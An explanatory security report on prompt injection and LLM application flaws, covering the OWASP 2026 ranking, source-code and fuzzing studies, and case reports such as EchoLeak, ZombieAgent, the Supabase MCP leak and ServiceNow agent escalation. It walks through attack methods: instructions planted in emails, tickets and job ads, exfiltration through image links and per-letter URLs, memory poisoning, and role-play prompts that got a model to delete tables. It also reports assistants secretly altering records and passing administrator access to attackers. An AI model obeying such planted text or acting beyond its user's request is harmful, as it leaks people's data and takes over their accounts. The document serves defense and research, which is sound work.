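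The 7,714 incidents are not necessarily successful attacks, because the total combines two kinds of record. A vulnerability database can list a flaw that a researcher reported before anyone exploited it, while a database of harms records events that affected someone.

The practitioners' vote still made up 75% of the ranking and the incident data 25%. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*, the project leads did not want one noisy year of data to overturn the judgment of people who do the work. To see how much protection this gives a popular choice, suppose that voters and incidents each give a risk a score from 0 to 1, and that

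final score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents.

In a simplified version of the method, a risk with a perfect vote score and no incidents would score 0.75. Another risk with a perfect incident score would need a vote score above two-thirds to rank higher, so a risk can stay first on votes alone.

Prompt injection stayed first, although it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, and it rose from ninth to seventh. The vote and the incidents agreed on excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third.

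Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth, the largest drop on the list, even though OWASP widened the category's scope. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article from a company that sells security-testing tools, describes two additions: terminals and programming tools that interpret escape sequences (special characters that control the display), and programs that automatically fetch links or images mentioned in a reply. If the shop's chat window fetched images this way, an attacker could get the assistant to mention an image whose web address contained a customer's order details. The browser would send those details to the attacker's server when it tried to load the image, without the customer clicking anything.

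Advait Patel, an engineer who created a security tool for OWASP, told ReversingLabs that output handling fell in the ranking because the risks above it had become more urgent. That is possible, since a ranking shows only order and a risk can grow and still drop five places. The ranking also depends on how OWASP divides risks into entries. The misinformation entry now includes wrong answers that lead to wrong actions in other software. If the assistant invents a 60-day return period and the server copies it into an order record, the event could count as misinformation, as improper output handling, or as excessive agency if the assistant should never have had permission to change the record. OWASP also has a separate list for agents, which applies instead when a model has tools, memory and its own downstream effects.

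Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees that excessive agency deserves third place. He argued to ReversingLabs that AI systems need considerable freedom to find and repair their own security gaps, so restricting them could make them less secure. This may be a good reason to give a maintenance agent access to source code, but not to let the shop's support assistant read 40,000 orders.

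### Why there are so few recorded injections

OWASP attributes the low number of injection incidents to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine). On this view, the count understates the danger because organizations are spending money to prevent incidents.

This could be true, but the incident data cannot confirm it. If defense were the reason, well-defended applications should suffer fewer successful injections than poorly defended ones that face similar attacks. Testing this would require a count of attempts and some information about each application's defenses, including applications that were not harmed. Incident data leaves out most of that. OWASP would presumably have treated a high count as evidence of danger too, so the explanation needs support from other evidence.

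Some of OWASP's other findings don't fit this explanation well. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, the defenses that keep incidents down are probably outside the model, such as tight limits on what it may do. Those limits should also make excessive-agency incidents rare, but excessive agency is one of the risks where the incident record supported the voters' concern. The two findings could still be compatible if most of those incidents came from the model's own errors rather than attacks, since the category covers both.

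The number of recorded injections depends on several things besides defense:

recorded = attempts × share that succeed × share noticed × share traced × share published.

Here "traced" means that someone worked out that an injection caused the harm. The table gives two sets of invented numbers.

| | Strong defense | Weak defense |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Share that succeed | 0.1% | 10% |
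| Successful attacks | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share noticed | 20% | 10% |
| Share of those traced to an injection | 25% | 10% |
| Share of those published | 10% | 5% |
| Recorded incidents | 5 | 5 |

The weakly defended applications suffer ten times as many successful attacks, but the public record is the same in both columns. Favoring one column over the other would require evidence about the rows in between.

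A count may be low because flaws were never published. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their data omits flaws that companies kept confidential or that maintainers did not report properly. A company that finds an injection flaw in its own assistant can often change the code without disclosing the problem. New laws may not increase disclosure much. A European reporting requirement took effect in September 2026, but Constantin (2026) writes in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* that it has a different focus.

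Tracing an incident to an injection is difficult even for a company that wants to report it. Suppose a planted review leads the shop's assistant to reveal a customer's address, and the shop learns about the leak when the customer complains. To find the cause, the shop would need a saved copy of the exact text the model read, because the seller may have edited the review since. Even with that copy, the shop has no reliable way to establish which part of the input caused the call. It might reasonably record the event as a data leak or a model error.

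Even if the incident is described correctly, it could be filed under another heading. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), an article on a French-language security blog, explains that OWASP arranges its risks in three layers: injection is an entry point, output handling and agency pass the attack along, and disclosure of sensitive information is one of the final harms. The planted review involves all three layers. A classifier that assigns each incident to only one risk could easily file this one under disclosure, because that is what the victim noticed and reported.

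Vulnerability databases add to this problem because they list flaws in specific software, and a model's tendency to follow planted text is not a bug in one version of a library. Somebody who steers a model into running code will probably report the function that ran it. Many of Ma and colleagues' 41 flaws carry standard labels such as code injection or SQL injection, which describe the sink, not the model. Even if OWASP's classifiers had counted all 41 as prompt injection, they would make up only about 0.6% of 6,639 incidents. Mislabeled flaws in open-source software therefore cannot explain many missing injections, although mislabeled incidents in deployed products might.

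Attackers may also have less need for injection than security teams fear. Nearly half of the exposed services in Wang and colleagues' scan had a known flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely, often without involving the model. An attacker who can use one of those flaws has little reason to try injection. This would keep the number of injections low for now, but an unprotected assistant would be no safer, and attackers might turn to injection as developers fix the easier flaws.

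Public records are much better evidence of severity than of frequency. The LlamaIndex and ChuanhuChatGPT entries are enough to establish that a model's output could create files on a server and run scripts in other people's browsers, even though each is a single case. A frequency also needs a denominator, such as the number of assistants in use or the number of requests they handle, and the counts of 41 flaws and 6,639 incidents don't include one. A company can calculate a frequency from its own logs. If the shop's server refused 12 of 50,000 order lookups in a month because the order belonged to someone else, the shop would know that 0.024% of lookups were improper. It would still need to determine how many of the 12 were attacks and how many were mistyped order numbers.

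## Source-code studies that trace output to dangerous functions

Ma and colleagues' LiLCVE dataset contains 116 flaws, all of them already reported. To find unreported flaws, researchers search source code for routes from untrusted text to dangerous functions, usually with taint analysis, a method decades older than language models.

Suppose the shop has an ordinary search box for orders, with no model behind it, and a careless developer writes this:

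```
number = read_search_box()
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = " + number
database.execute(query)
```

Taint analysis marks `number` as tainted because it comes from a customer, and follows the value through the program. `query` contains `number`, so it becomes tainted too. The last line passes `query` to a function that runs database commands. That function is on the analyst's list of sinks, so the analysis reports a path. If the code had first converted `number` to an integer, the analysis could have removed the mark, because an integer cannot contain a command.

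Most programs also call functions whose code the analysis does not cover. For each one, the analysis needs a summary of which inputs affect the output. For example, a function that joins two pieces of text passes on taint from both, while one that returns today's date passes on none.

### Where a model breaks the trace

Now suppose a model writes the query, working from the developer's instructions, a description of the tables and the customer's question. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, point out that nobody can write a summary for this call by reading code. They represent it as

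output = M(T[p₁, …, pₙ]),

where T is the prompt template, p₁ to pₙ are the values that the program inserts into it, and M is the model. The model might copy a value word for word, paraphrase it, reduce it to a yes or no, or ignore it. The same value can have a different fate in a different template.

CodeQL and Semgrep, two widely used analysis tools, do not treat a model's reply as untrusted, so they miss any path that runs through a model. Marking every reply as tainted recovers those paths but also produces many false alarms. According to Xu and colleagues, TaintP2X (2026) also treats the model's output as tainted and follows it to dangerous functions, but it uses a language model to discard false alarms. This analysis covers the part of the path that the developer wrote, but does not show whether an attacker's words can get into the output.

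### LLMSmith's search for code execution

*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, preprint 2023, published with larger counts in 2024) avoided the problem by leaving the model out of the automated search. RCE, or remote code execution, means that an attacker runs code on somebody else's machine. The paper's tool, LLMSmith, starts at functions that run code, such as Python's `exec`, and traces back through their callers until it reaches a function that application developers use directly. In LangChain, a popular framework, one such chain of calls leads from a function for asking questions about a spreadsheet to `exec`.

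LLMSmith's method is cruder than taint analysis because it records which functions call each other but not which values they pass, so the researchers checked the values by hand. LLMSmith found 51 chains in 11 frameworks in under a minute, and 44 of them could run arbitrary code. PyCG, an existing tool that analyzes whole programs, found 13 chains and had produced nothing for LangChain or LlamaIndex after 24 hours.

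The chains led to 20 vulnerabilities, of which 19 allowed code execution and one allowed reading and writing files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of them. An attacker could trigger three of the 20 without steering a model, using an uploaded file or a direct web request.

Liu and colleagues then tested 51 web applications that seemed likely to use the vulnerable functions. A model can invent plausible results for code that never ran, so they asked for results that the models of the time could not work out unaided, such as the hash of a random string. Next they tried simple system commands. If those failed, they tried to override the developer's instructions or get around restrictions on the code.

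The researchers succeeded against 17 applications, running code on 16 and attacking the database of the other. They could take lasting control of the server on 14 applications, and could gain administrator privileges on 4 of those.

The researchers had looked for applications that were likely to be vulnerable, so one in three is not an estimate for applications in general. Only two of the 34 failures were due to protection around code execution. In the other 32, thirteen applications malfunctioned, ten could not run code, three restricted what users could type, and six failed for other reasons. Of the 20 applications that passed the hash test, 16 let the researchers run system commands.

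The attacks worked on 14 of 24 applications with public source code but only 3 of 27 without it. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to what an attacker can learn from the code. But part of it arises because nine applications in the second group could not run code, compared with one in the first.

The two protected applications ran the model's code in the user's own browser with Pyodide, a version of Python. A user who steers the model then controls only their own browser and can't use the server's permissions. An attacker who plants text could still run code in another user's browser, so this protects the application better than it protects its users. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers rarely run code this way because Pyodide supports few libraries and is slow to load.

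Filtering the code was less successful. PandasAI, a framework for asking questions about data tables, restricted which keywords and functions the generated code could use. The researchers got around these restrictions with other Python features, although they also had to override the framework's instructions to the model.

### When the model writes a database query

The one database attack in that study belongs to a class that Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, in *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, published in 2025, examined in detail. They built a job-listing site with a chat feature based on LangChain. The feature answers a question in three steps:

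1. LangChain sends the model the question and a description of the database tables, and the model writes a query.
2. LangChain runs the query.
3. LangChain sends the results to the model, which writes an answer in plain language.

A basic version runs one query per question, while an agent version can run several. The site's database account had permission to do anything.

With LangChain's default instructions, GPT-3.5 wrote whatever query a user asked for, including one that deleted the table of users. The researchers then added instructions never to change data and to return only the logged-in user's records. A direct request to delete the table now failed, but the deletion worked when they told the model to play a database assistant that could run any query. They got another user's email address just by claiming to be that user. Both attacks succeeded in all 20 trials.

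An attacker can also leave text in the database for the model to read later. In one test, the researchers put an instruction in a job advertisement. When another user asked about jobs, the query results brought the advertisement into the prompt, and the model replied that there were no jobs. This worked every time in the basic version and 60% of the time in the agent version. In all 20 trials of a second advertisement, the agent replaced a victim's email address with the attacker's, which could let the attacker reset the password, and then answered the victim's original question without mentioning the change. To find this path, taint analysis would have to follow the text into the database during one user's session and out again during another's.

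Two hired security analysts then each spent up to three hours attacking each of five open-source applications. They succeeded in 22 of 23 combinations of application, model and attack. A language model the researchers had trained to write attack prompts succeeded in 11. None of the applications had instructions limiting whose records the model could read. One of them, Dataherald, used ordinary code to block database changes, which ruled out the attacks that depended on them.

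Pedro and colleagues built four defenses and tested them against their own attacks.

| Defense | How it works | Attacks it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Query checking | Code rejects any query that would change data | Deleting tables and changing records, including through planted text |
| Query rewriting | Code limits sensitive tables to the current user's rows | Reading other users' records |
| Preloading | The application puts the user's own data in the prompt, so the model has less need to query | Reading other users' records |
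| Guard model | A second model looks for planted instructions in the query results | False answers and multi-step attacks from planted text |

The first two are ordinary code and add less than 2 milliseconds each. Preloading is weaker than it looks in the table, because an attacker may be able to get the model to query the database anyway. Preloading is safest if the application also removes the model's access to the relevant database tables.

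The guard model detected 99.55% of 1,120 malicious texts, so it missed about five. Many of the 1,120 were a language model's rewordings of the analysts' attacks, and none came from someone repeatedly trying to get past the guard. The guard raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results, but that sample is too small to rule out a troublesome false-alarm rate. A guard that wrongly blocked 2% of harmless results would still have about a 5% chance of blocking none of the 150.

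### Why parameterized queries are not enough

A developer can repair the shop's search box with a parameterized query:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = ?
```

The database then treats whatever arrives in place of the question mark only as a value, whether a customer or a model supplies it.

If the model writes the whole query, as in `DELETE FROM orders`, there is no fixed command to protect and no inserted value for the database to keep separate. Requiring the model to use question-mark placeholders for values would not help, since it would still write everything around them. Pedro and colleagues note that tools for detecting SQL injection have the same difficulty because they rely on a fixed template with gaps. The researchers' first recommendation is to give the model parameterized queries or functions to call instead of letting it write SQL.

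That is the best choice for looking up an order, but it restricts open-ended questions. A customer might ask which of their orders over $50 arrived late last spring, and the shop cannot prepare a query for every question. If the shop lets the model write queries, the database account's permissions matter much more.

A read-only account blocks `DELETE` no matter how the model came to write it, but it still lets a customer read the 39,997 orders that aren't theirs. Row-level permissions prevent this. The shop attaches a rule to the orders table that shows each customer only their own rows, and the database applies it to every query. `SELECT * FROM orders` then returns three orders instead of 40,000. This resembles query rewriting, but the database enforces the rule itself, so the shop doesn't need a parser that can handle every query a model might write.

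The database also has to know which customer is logged in, and the model's query must not be able to change that. In PostgreSQL, for example, developers sometimes store the customer's number in a session setting that any query can alter, so a steered model could change the number and then read another customer's orders. Separate database accounts, or code that stops the model's query from changing the setting, would prevent this.

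None of these permissions would have stopped the advertisement that made the model report that there were no jobs, because the user was allowed to read the advertisement and the query was harmless.

### Predicting which prompt content reaches a sink

TaintP2X covers the path from a model's output to a dangerous function. Xu and colleagues tried to cover the earlier step, from the prompt to the output, with a system called PRISM. They used real Python applications to collect 8,119 examples, each pairing a value in a prompt with the resulting output. They then defined 25 labels for what can happen to the value. The labels describe how much of it survives, from an exact copy to no trace, and whether the output is prose, structured data or something a computer can run.

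Three language models labeled every example independently, discussed their disagreements and kept the labels that at least two of them chose. PRISM treats a value as unable to affect the output only if all its labels are in a blocked group. That group covers values that the model ignored, refused to act on, or could not use because it lacked information or tools. In 7.0% of the examples, the value was blocked. Otherwise, PRISM applies a simple rule:

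the output is tainted if at least one tainted value can reach it.

A second language model then analyzes the program's code and predicts whether the output reaches a particular sink. Xu and colleagues tested the combination on 353 pairs, each made up of a prompt value and a sink. In 110 of these pairs, human reviewers had judged that an attacker who controlled the value could affect the sink. The table shows counts calculated from the published percentages.

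| Method | Real paths found, of 110 | False alarms, of 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that every value gets through | 110 | 243 |
| Ask GPT-5.5 about the whole path | 43 | 19 |
| Ask DeepSeek-v4 about the whole path | 75 | 54 |
| PRISM, with GPT-5.5 reading the code | 103 | 39 |

(The paper's error analysis gives 17 missed paths and 17 false alarms for PRISM, which matches none of its published results.)

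PRISM is clearly the most useful of these methods, but the labels probably contribute less than the paper claims. They can only change a "yes" to a "no", so they cannot explain why PRISM found 60 more real paths than GPT-5.5 did alone. That improvement must come from the second step, where the model analyzes only the program's code. Most of the benefit may come from assuming that the output is untrusted and tracing it carefully.

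The labels may be more useful for deciding what to review first. Values that shaped generated shell commands reached a sink in 7 of 8 pairs, and values that shaped generated code reached one in 52 of 61. Values that the model only summarized reached a sink in none of the 11 pairs.

A more serious weakness is that the labels come from plausible, ordinary values. A model summarizing a complaint might ignore the customer's name, so PRISM could label the name as blocked. But a customer could enter an instruction as their name, and the model might not ignore it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if the labels are right.

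### Flaws that span several tools

Another approach is fuzzing, or running a program on many generated inputs and watching for dangerous behavior. AgentFuzz (2025) used it to look for taint-style flaws in agents. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) argue in *ChainFuzzer* that such work concentrates on one tool call at a time and so misses flaws that arise from combinations of calls. Suppose an assistant for the shop's staff can download a supplier's file, save it, and run saved scripts. Together, these tools let the supplier run code on the shop's server, even though each may be reasonable on its own.

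ChainFuzzer first looks for tools whose inputs can reach a dangerous function, and it found 199 among the 998 tools of 20 popular open-source agents. It then works backward to other tools that could supply those inputs, either directly or through a shared file or database, to form chains of tools. A language model discards chains that no sensible task would use, which left 2,388. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand, and 183 were correct at every step.

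To get an agent to follow the chain, ChainFuzzer next writes a request that calls for the tools in order, runs the agent, and revises the request wherever the agent departed from the chain. In a sample of 200 chains, the agent completed the chain in 27.05% of runs with the first request and 95.45% after revision. ChainFuzzer then adds malicious content to the request or to something a tool reads, and checks what happens at the sink.

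Wu and colleagues confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 agents, and 302 of these vulnerabilities needed more than one tool. This is good evidence that testing tools separately misses most of the flaws. It is weaker evidence about how much excess access people have, because the malicious content came from the user's own request in 225 of the flaws. If the agent runs on the user's own computer and is supposed to run commands, that user may gain nothing new. The flaw is serious when the agent runs on a company's server, which is the case Wu and colleagues have in mind.

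The other 140 flaws involved malicious content in material that a tool read. In these cases the user may be a victim, but ChainFuzzer still wrote the user's request so that it would lead the agent through the right tools. A real attacker who plants a file has to wait for someone to request a task that uses the file in the right way.

Wu and colleagues recommend putting protection at the sink and at the boundaries between tools. A tool that accepts any shell command could instead accept a few values for a fixed command. They also recommend tracking information flow between tools so that the application can refuse to run text from a web page as a command.

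### Flaws in tool servers

Developers can connect models to tools that other people provide through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A program called an MCP server lists its tools, with a name, a description and an input format for each. The model receives this list but not the tools' code. If the shop used a ready-made server for its payment service, it would depend on how carefully somebody else had written the refund tool.

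*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collects 53 reported vulnerabilities in 45 open-source MCP servers. In 43 of the vulnerabilities, untrusted input reached a sensitive operation, and 27 of those let an attacker inject system commands. Forty of the 53 took effect when a model called a tool, and the other 13 when the server registered its tools.

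In mcp-markdownify-server, the document converter mentioned earlier, for example, the tool for converting web pages checked only that the address was not empty, so somebody could steer a model into fetching private pages that only the server could reach. The developers responded by blocking private addresses, but a user pointed out that there were still known ways around the new check. Of 41 flaws that developers had tried to fix, 4 remained exploitable. On average, fixes took 37.3 days and changed 203.6 lines of code.

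Because repairs are slow, Shi and colleagues tried changing the tools' descriptions instead. Their system, SpellSmith, adds warnings about risky inputs to each description and instructs the model to reconsider each call before making it. They tested it on GPT-4o with 792 malicious prompts. Attacks succeeded in 56.61% of trials without defenses, 6.69% with the new descriptions, and 0.04% when the model also reconsidered its calls.

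The reduction is impressive, but the accuracy of the warnings may not matter much. Descriptions that warned of the wrong vulnerability cut the success rate to 9.89%, compared with 21.63% for a general warning. The descriptions may work largely by making the model more suspicious. All the test prompts were malicious, so the experiment does not measure how often a suspicious model would refuse legitimate requests. The vulnerable code also stays in place, and the next application to connect to the server might leave out the warnings.

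### From a traced path to a working attack

An application can be unsafe even when taint analysis finds no path to a dangerous function. Xu and colleagues found that most of the paths PRISM missed ran through frameworks and indirect calls that were hard to follow. Some harmful actions, such as looking up a neighbor's order through a parameterized query, involve no dangerous function. The analyst could add the lookup to the list of sinks, but the analysis would then flag legitimate lookups too, because the path through the code is the same whoever owns the order.

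When the analysis finds a path, an attacker still has to get the model to write text that exploits it. Liu and colleagues found that some frameworks' long instructions accidentally made this harder because a short malicious request had less influence among the other text. They could often overcome this by rewording the request.

Wu and colleagues measured how much rewording malicious content affects an attack's success. They took 100 flaws that ChainFuzzer had already confirmed in agents running GPT-5.1 and made five attempts on each. Repeating the same content succeeded in 18.2% of attempts, while using five altered versions succeeded in 88.6%. Testing only with repeated content would make the flaws look much less exploitable than they are. But the higher figure applies only to flaws known to work, so it does not measure what share of traced paths an attacker could use. For command injection,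 an attempt counted as successful once attacker-influenced text reached the function that runs commands, even if the command did no damage.

Whether an attack works can depend on the model too. Xu and colleagues also tested PRISM on OpenClaw, a widely used personal assistant, and it correctly classified the vulnerable and repaired versions of six flaws. They chose these flaws by trying to reproduce every closed report of prompt injection in the project with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only six of the attacks still worked, and the researchers attribute the other failures to the models' safety training. An application that relies on this protection could lose it by switching to a cheaper model, even if the code leading to the sink stays the same.

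## Case reports from deployed products

Researchers need to read an application's code to analyze it statically, and the companies behind the most popular assistants mostly keep theirs private. Outsiders can still test the finished product, and if an attack works, they usually report it to the vendor and publish an account after the fix. Each account traces one attack from the planted text to its effect, in software that people use every day.

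The reports on Microsoft 365 Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT, Supabase and ServiceNow all describe researchers' demonstrations. In each, someone with few or no permissions plants text that another person's assistant later reads. Real attackers exploited an account-recovery assistant at Meta without needing to plant any text.

### Leaks through links and images

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving emails, documents and chats that the employee has permission to read. Only employees can use it, but anyone can email them. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that one email could get internal data out of Copilot without the recipient clicking anything. They named the flaw EchoLeak.

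*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the attack worked. Copilot retrieves only what seems relevant to a question, so it would rarely retrieve an email about a single subject. The researchers wrote a long email with sections on many everyday office topics and repeated their instructions in each. Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions missed the email because the text read like a request to a human colleague and never mentioned AI.

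When the employee later asked about one of those topics, the email entered Copilot's input along with internal documents. The planted instructions had Copilot put the most sensitive information it could find into the web address of an image, so the browser would send that information to the attacker when loading the image.

The attack bypassed two more protections. Copilot removed outside links and images from its replies, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them in Markdown, the notation Copilot uses for formatting. The web page also had a content security policy, which is a list of domains from which the browser may load images. The list did not include the attacker's domain, but it did include a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it was given. The browser contacted this service, which then contacted the attacker's server.

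The attacker was therefore using two confused deputies. Copilot had the employee's permission to read internal data, and Teams had permission to contact an outside server, which the browser lacked. Ravia compares Copilot to a Unix program that runs with its owner's permissions when somebody else starts it. The attack could expose anything in Copilot's input at the time, including the chat history and retrieved documents. This was less than everything the employee could open, but the attacker could ask for the most valuable part.

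Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on June 11. Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call the attack the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from a production system. The theft was a test, and they write that the private report and fix prevented harm.

The shop could avoid this leak by displaying the assistant's replies as plain text, or by showing only its own images. If it still displayed links, a customer who clicked one could send out the same data.

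Microsoft's problem was harder, because many of its services fetch web addresses. Okemwa (2026), in *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing*, reported another Copilot flaw in June 2026, which exposed company files and login codes. On December 3, 2026, the researchers who had found EchoLeak, by then working for Cato Networks, published three more ways to get data out, which they called ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) describes them:

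- Copilot put the data in an image address, and Bing fetched it.
- Copilot created a document containing a link, and a Microsoft background service opened the link while processing the file.
- Copilot ran Python code that got around the network restrictions on its code interpreter.

Microsoft patched all three between September 17 and November 15, and Cato knew of no affected customers. A browser's content security policy would not help against any of them, because the requests came from servers. The wording trick also still worked. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed one that looked like a routine business requirement. Microsoft had fixed the routes for sending data out that researchers reported, but planted text could still get Copilot to look for others.

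### From reading a calendar to writing in it

Google's assistant Gemini reads the titles, attendees and descriptions of a user's calendar events to answer questions about them. Researchers at the security company Miggo sent a user an invitation with instructions in its description. The instructions had no effect until the user asked an ordinary question, such as whether they had any meetings on Tuesday.

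Gemini then summarized the user's meetings for a day, including private ones, and created a new event with the summary in its description. The user saw only a harmless answer. The Hacker News, a security news site, reported in January 2026 that many companies' calendar settings made the new event visible to the attacker.

The attacker had no permission to read the private meetings, but Gemini had the user's permission to read them and to create events. Filtering links and images would not have helped, because the data never left Google Calendar. An ownership check would not have helped either, because the meetings and the new event both belonged to the user. If Gemini had been able to read the calendar but not write to it, its summary of the meetings could have reached only the user, at least by this route.

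A confirmation step might also have worked, but only if it showed the event's full description and who could see it. A prompt that read only "Create an event on Tuesday?" would look harmless to most people.

The request contains little suspicious wording for a filter to detect. Miggo pointed out that a user could plausibly have made the same request, and that it became harmful only when Gemini carried it out with its tools' permissions. Google confirmed and addressed the flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*.

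Calendars are only one example of a place where an assistant can write and an attacker can read. Praetorian, another security company, showed that an assistant could leak its developer's instructions through form fields. It warned that data might leak through any field, log, database entry or file an assistant can write to, however well the developer protects the chat window. In the shop, the assistant could leak data through a public reply to a product review.

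### Connected services and stored memory

Users can connect ChatGPT to services such as Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub, and its memory carries information from one conversation to later ones. *ZombieAgent*, a report from the security company Radware, describes attacks that used both features.

In the simplest version, the attacker sends an email containing instructions for ChatGPT, and the user later asks ChatGPT to do something with their Gmail inbox. ChatGPT reads the email, follows the instructions, and sends private data to the attacker by opening web addresses. The requests come from OpenAI's servers, so protections on the user's computer or company network do not detect them.

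OpenAI had already stopped ChatGPT from changing web addresses, because an earlier attack, ShadowLeak, relied on ChatGPT adding stolen data to the end of one. ChatGPT could still open addresses exactly as they appeared, so Radware's email supplied a separate address for each letter and digit. ChatGPT spelled out the data by opening them one at a time, and the attacker could read the result in the server's log.

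The restriction failed because a choice between fixed options also carries information. If a model can choose freely among n addresses, then

information per request = log₂(n) bits.

With 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, each request leaks one character, or about 5.2 bits. Leaking an order number like 20417 would take five requests. Even two addresses are enough to leak the answer to a yes-or-no question about the user's email. Fixing the addresses in advance would prevent the leak only if private data could not affect which ones the model opened, or when.

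Radware used ChatGPT's memory to make the attack last longer. OpenAI did not let ChatGPT use memory in a conversation where it had already used a connected service, or open an attacker's addresses from memory. But ChatGPT could use memory first and a connected service afterward. Radware prepared a file that made ChatGPT store two rules in memory when a user shared it. Under the first, whenever the user sent a message, ChatGPT would read a particular email from the attacker and follow its instructions. Under the second, it would save any sensitive information the user mentioned.

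The user had to share the file only once, and the rules still applied in new conversations. The email supplied the addresses, so the memory contained none and OpenAI's second restriction did not apply. Radware also showed that an attacker could alter a medical history stored in memory, which could lead ChatGPT to give harmful advice without sending any data out.

In another demonstration, ChatGPT collected email addresses from the inbox and passed them to the attacker's server, which sent the same malicious email to each address. The attack could spread this way as long as ChatGPT had permission to read the inbox, even if it had no permission to send email.

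Radware first reported the problem on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16. According to Ars Technica's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT can now open a link from an email only if the link is in a well-known public index or the user provided it. This restriction is better than the previous one because it limits who can supply the addresses, but it does not address instructions in memory that cause harm without opening a link.

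TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported in August 2026 that the security company Varonis had found a chain of flaws, called CoSnitch, that among other things let attackers plant lasting instructions in Copilot's memory. Microsoft patched the flaws on its servers.

### A database credential that ignored the access rules

Supabase provides databases for other companies' applications. Developers can connect a Supabase database to Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, through an MCP server. In the summer of 2025, a team called General Analysis showed how a customer could use this connection to read data from a private table.

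*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) summarizes an attack in which a customer files a support ticket that contains planted instructions. A developer later asks Cursor to list the latest tickets. Cursor's assistant reads the ticket, looks up a private table of access tokens for other services, and adds the tokens to the ticket as a new message, which the customer can read.

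The database had row-level permissions that would have blocked the customer's access to that table, but the assistant connected with the `service_role` credential, which bypasses them. If the shop's assistant used such a credential, the rule limiting each customer to their own three orders would not apply to it.

The developer may well have had the right to read every table, so limiting the assistant to the developer's permissions might not have helped. But listing tickets requires permission to read only one table, and with only that permission the assistant could not have found or posted the tokens. A fixed credential also gives the same access to whoever makes the request, so the assistant could still have read the whole database if a new support employee had asked for the tickets.

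Supabase replied that September in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025). It had received no reports of a customer losing data this way. It also objected that its MCP server does not bypass row-level permissions, which "remain fully enforced", but acknowledged that the server was operating with higher privileges in this case. Both statements can be true because the database's rules exempt certain credentials, so enforcing the rules correctly does not stop a server with such a credential from exposing a customer's tokens in a ticket.

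Supabase was more candid about its own defenses. It had wrapped query results in warnings not to follow any instructions they contained, and had experimented with using models to detect dangerous content, but these measures reduced the risk without eliminating it. Its main advice was never to connect an AI agent directly to production data (the data of real customers). It admitted that many people who build software with AI have no separate test database, so they are the least likely to follow this advice.

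Supabase also offers a read-only mode, which would have stopped the assistant from posting the tokens. Willison noted that Supabase already recommended this mode in its documentation, but he wanted much clearer warnings about planted text. Supabase's current setup instructions recommend the mode, but users have to turn it on themselves. Read-only access would not stop the assistant from reading the tokens and sending them out through another tool.

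### A junior user's ticket in an administrator's session

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support tickets and other internal work. Its Now Assist feature provides agents that can ask each other for help. Aaron Costello, then a researcher at the security company AppOmni, showed how a user with few permissions could exploit this ability.

Costello's test user could create tickets but could not read anyone else's. The user created a ticket whose description contained instructions for an agent to copy the text of another ticket into this one, and to find another agent if it could not do so itself. An administrator then asked an agent to categorize the ticket. That agent passed the planted instructions to a second agent, which could read and update records. The second agent copied the protected text into the test user's ticket, where the user could read it.

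By default, Now Assist agents run with the permissions of the person who started the conversation. This limits what a junior user can do by talking to an agent directly, but here it gave the planted text an administrator's access. The original task was only to categorize one ticket, but that limit was lost when the first agent passed on the request. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role, which would have let that user act without going through an agent.

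The attack worked with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection turned on. Three defaults made it possible: the standard models supported cooperation between agents, ServiceNow grouped agents in the same channel into a team, and each agent was visible to the others. The company told Costello that this behavior was intended and updated its documentation. Costello also described it to The Hacker News (2025) as "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options."

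AppOmni recommends separating agents into teams that can each do only one kind of task, and requiring a person to approve powerful actions. Separate teams are probably more dependable, because they work even if the administrator approves everything. The agent that categorizes tickets has no teammate that can do other kinds of tasks for it.

### Known abuse of Meta's recovery assistant

Instagram users who cannot log in can ask an AI support assistant for help. On May 31, 2026, instructions for using the assistant to take over other people's accounts circulated on Telegram. Krebs on Security (2026) described a video of the method. The attacker connected from an internet address near the account owner's home, opened a chat with the assistant, and asked it to link the account to a new email address. The attacker then received a code at that address and used it to reset the password.

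Attackers briefly put pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force. They also claimed to have seized short account names with a total resale value of more than half a million dollars.

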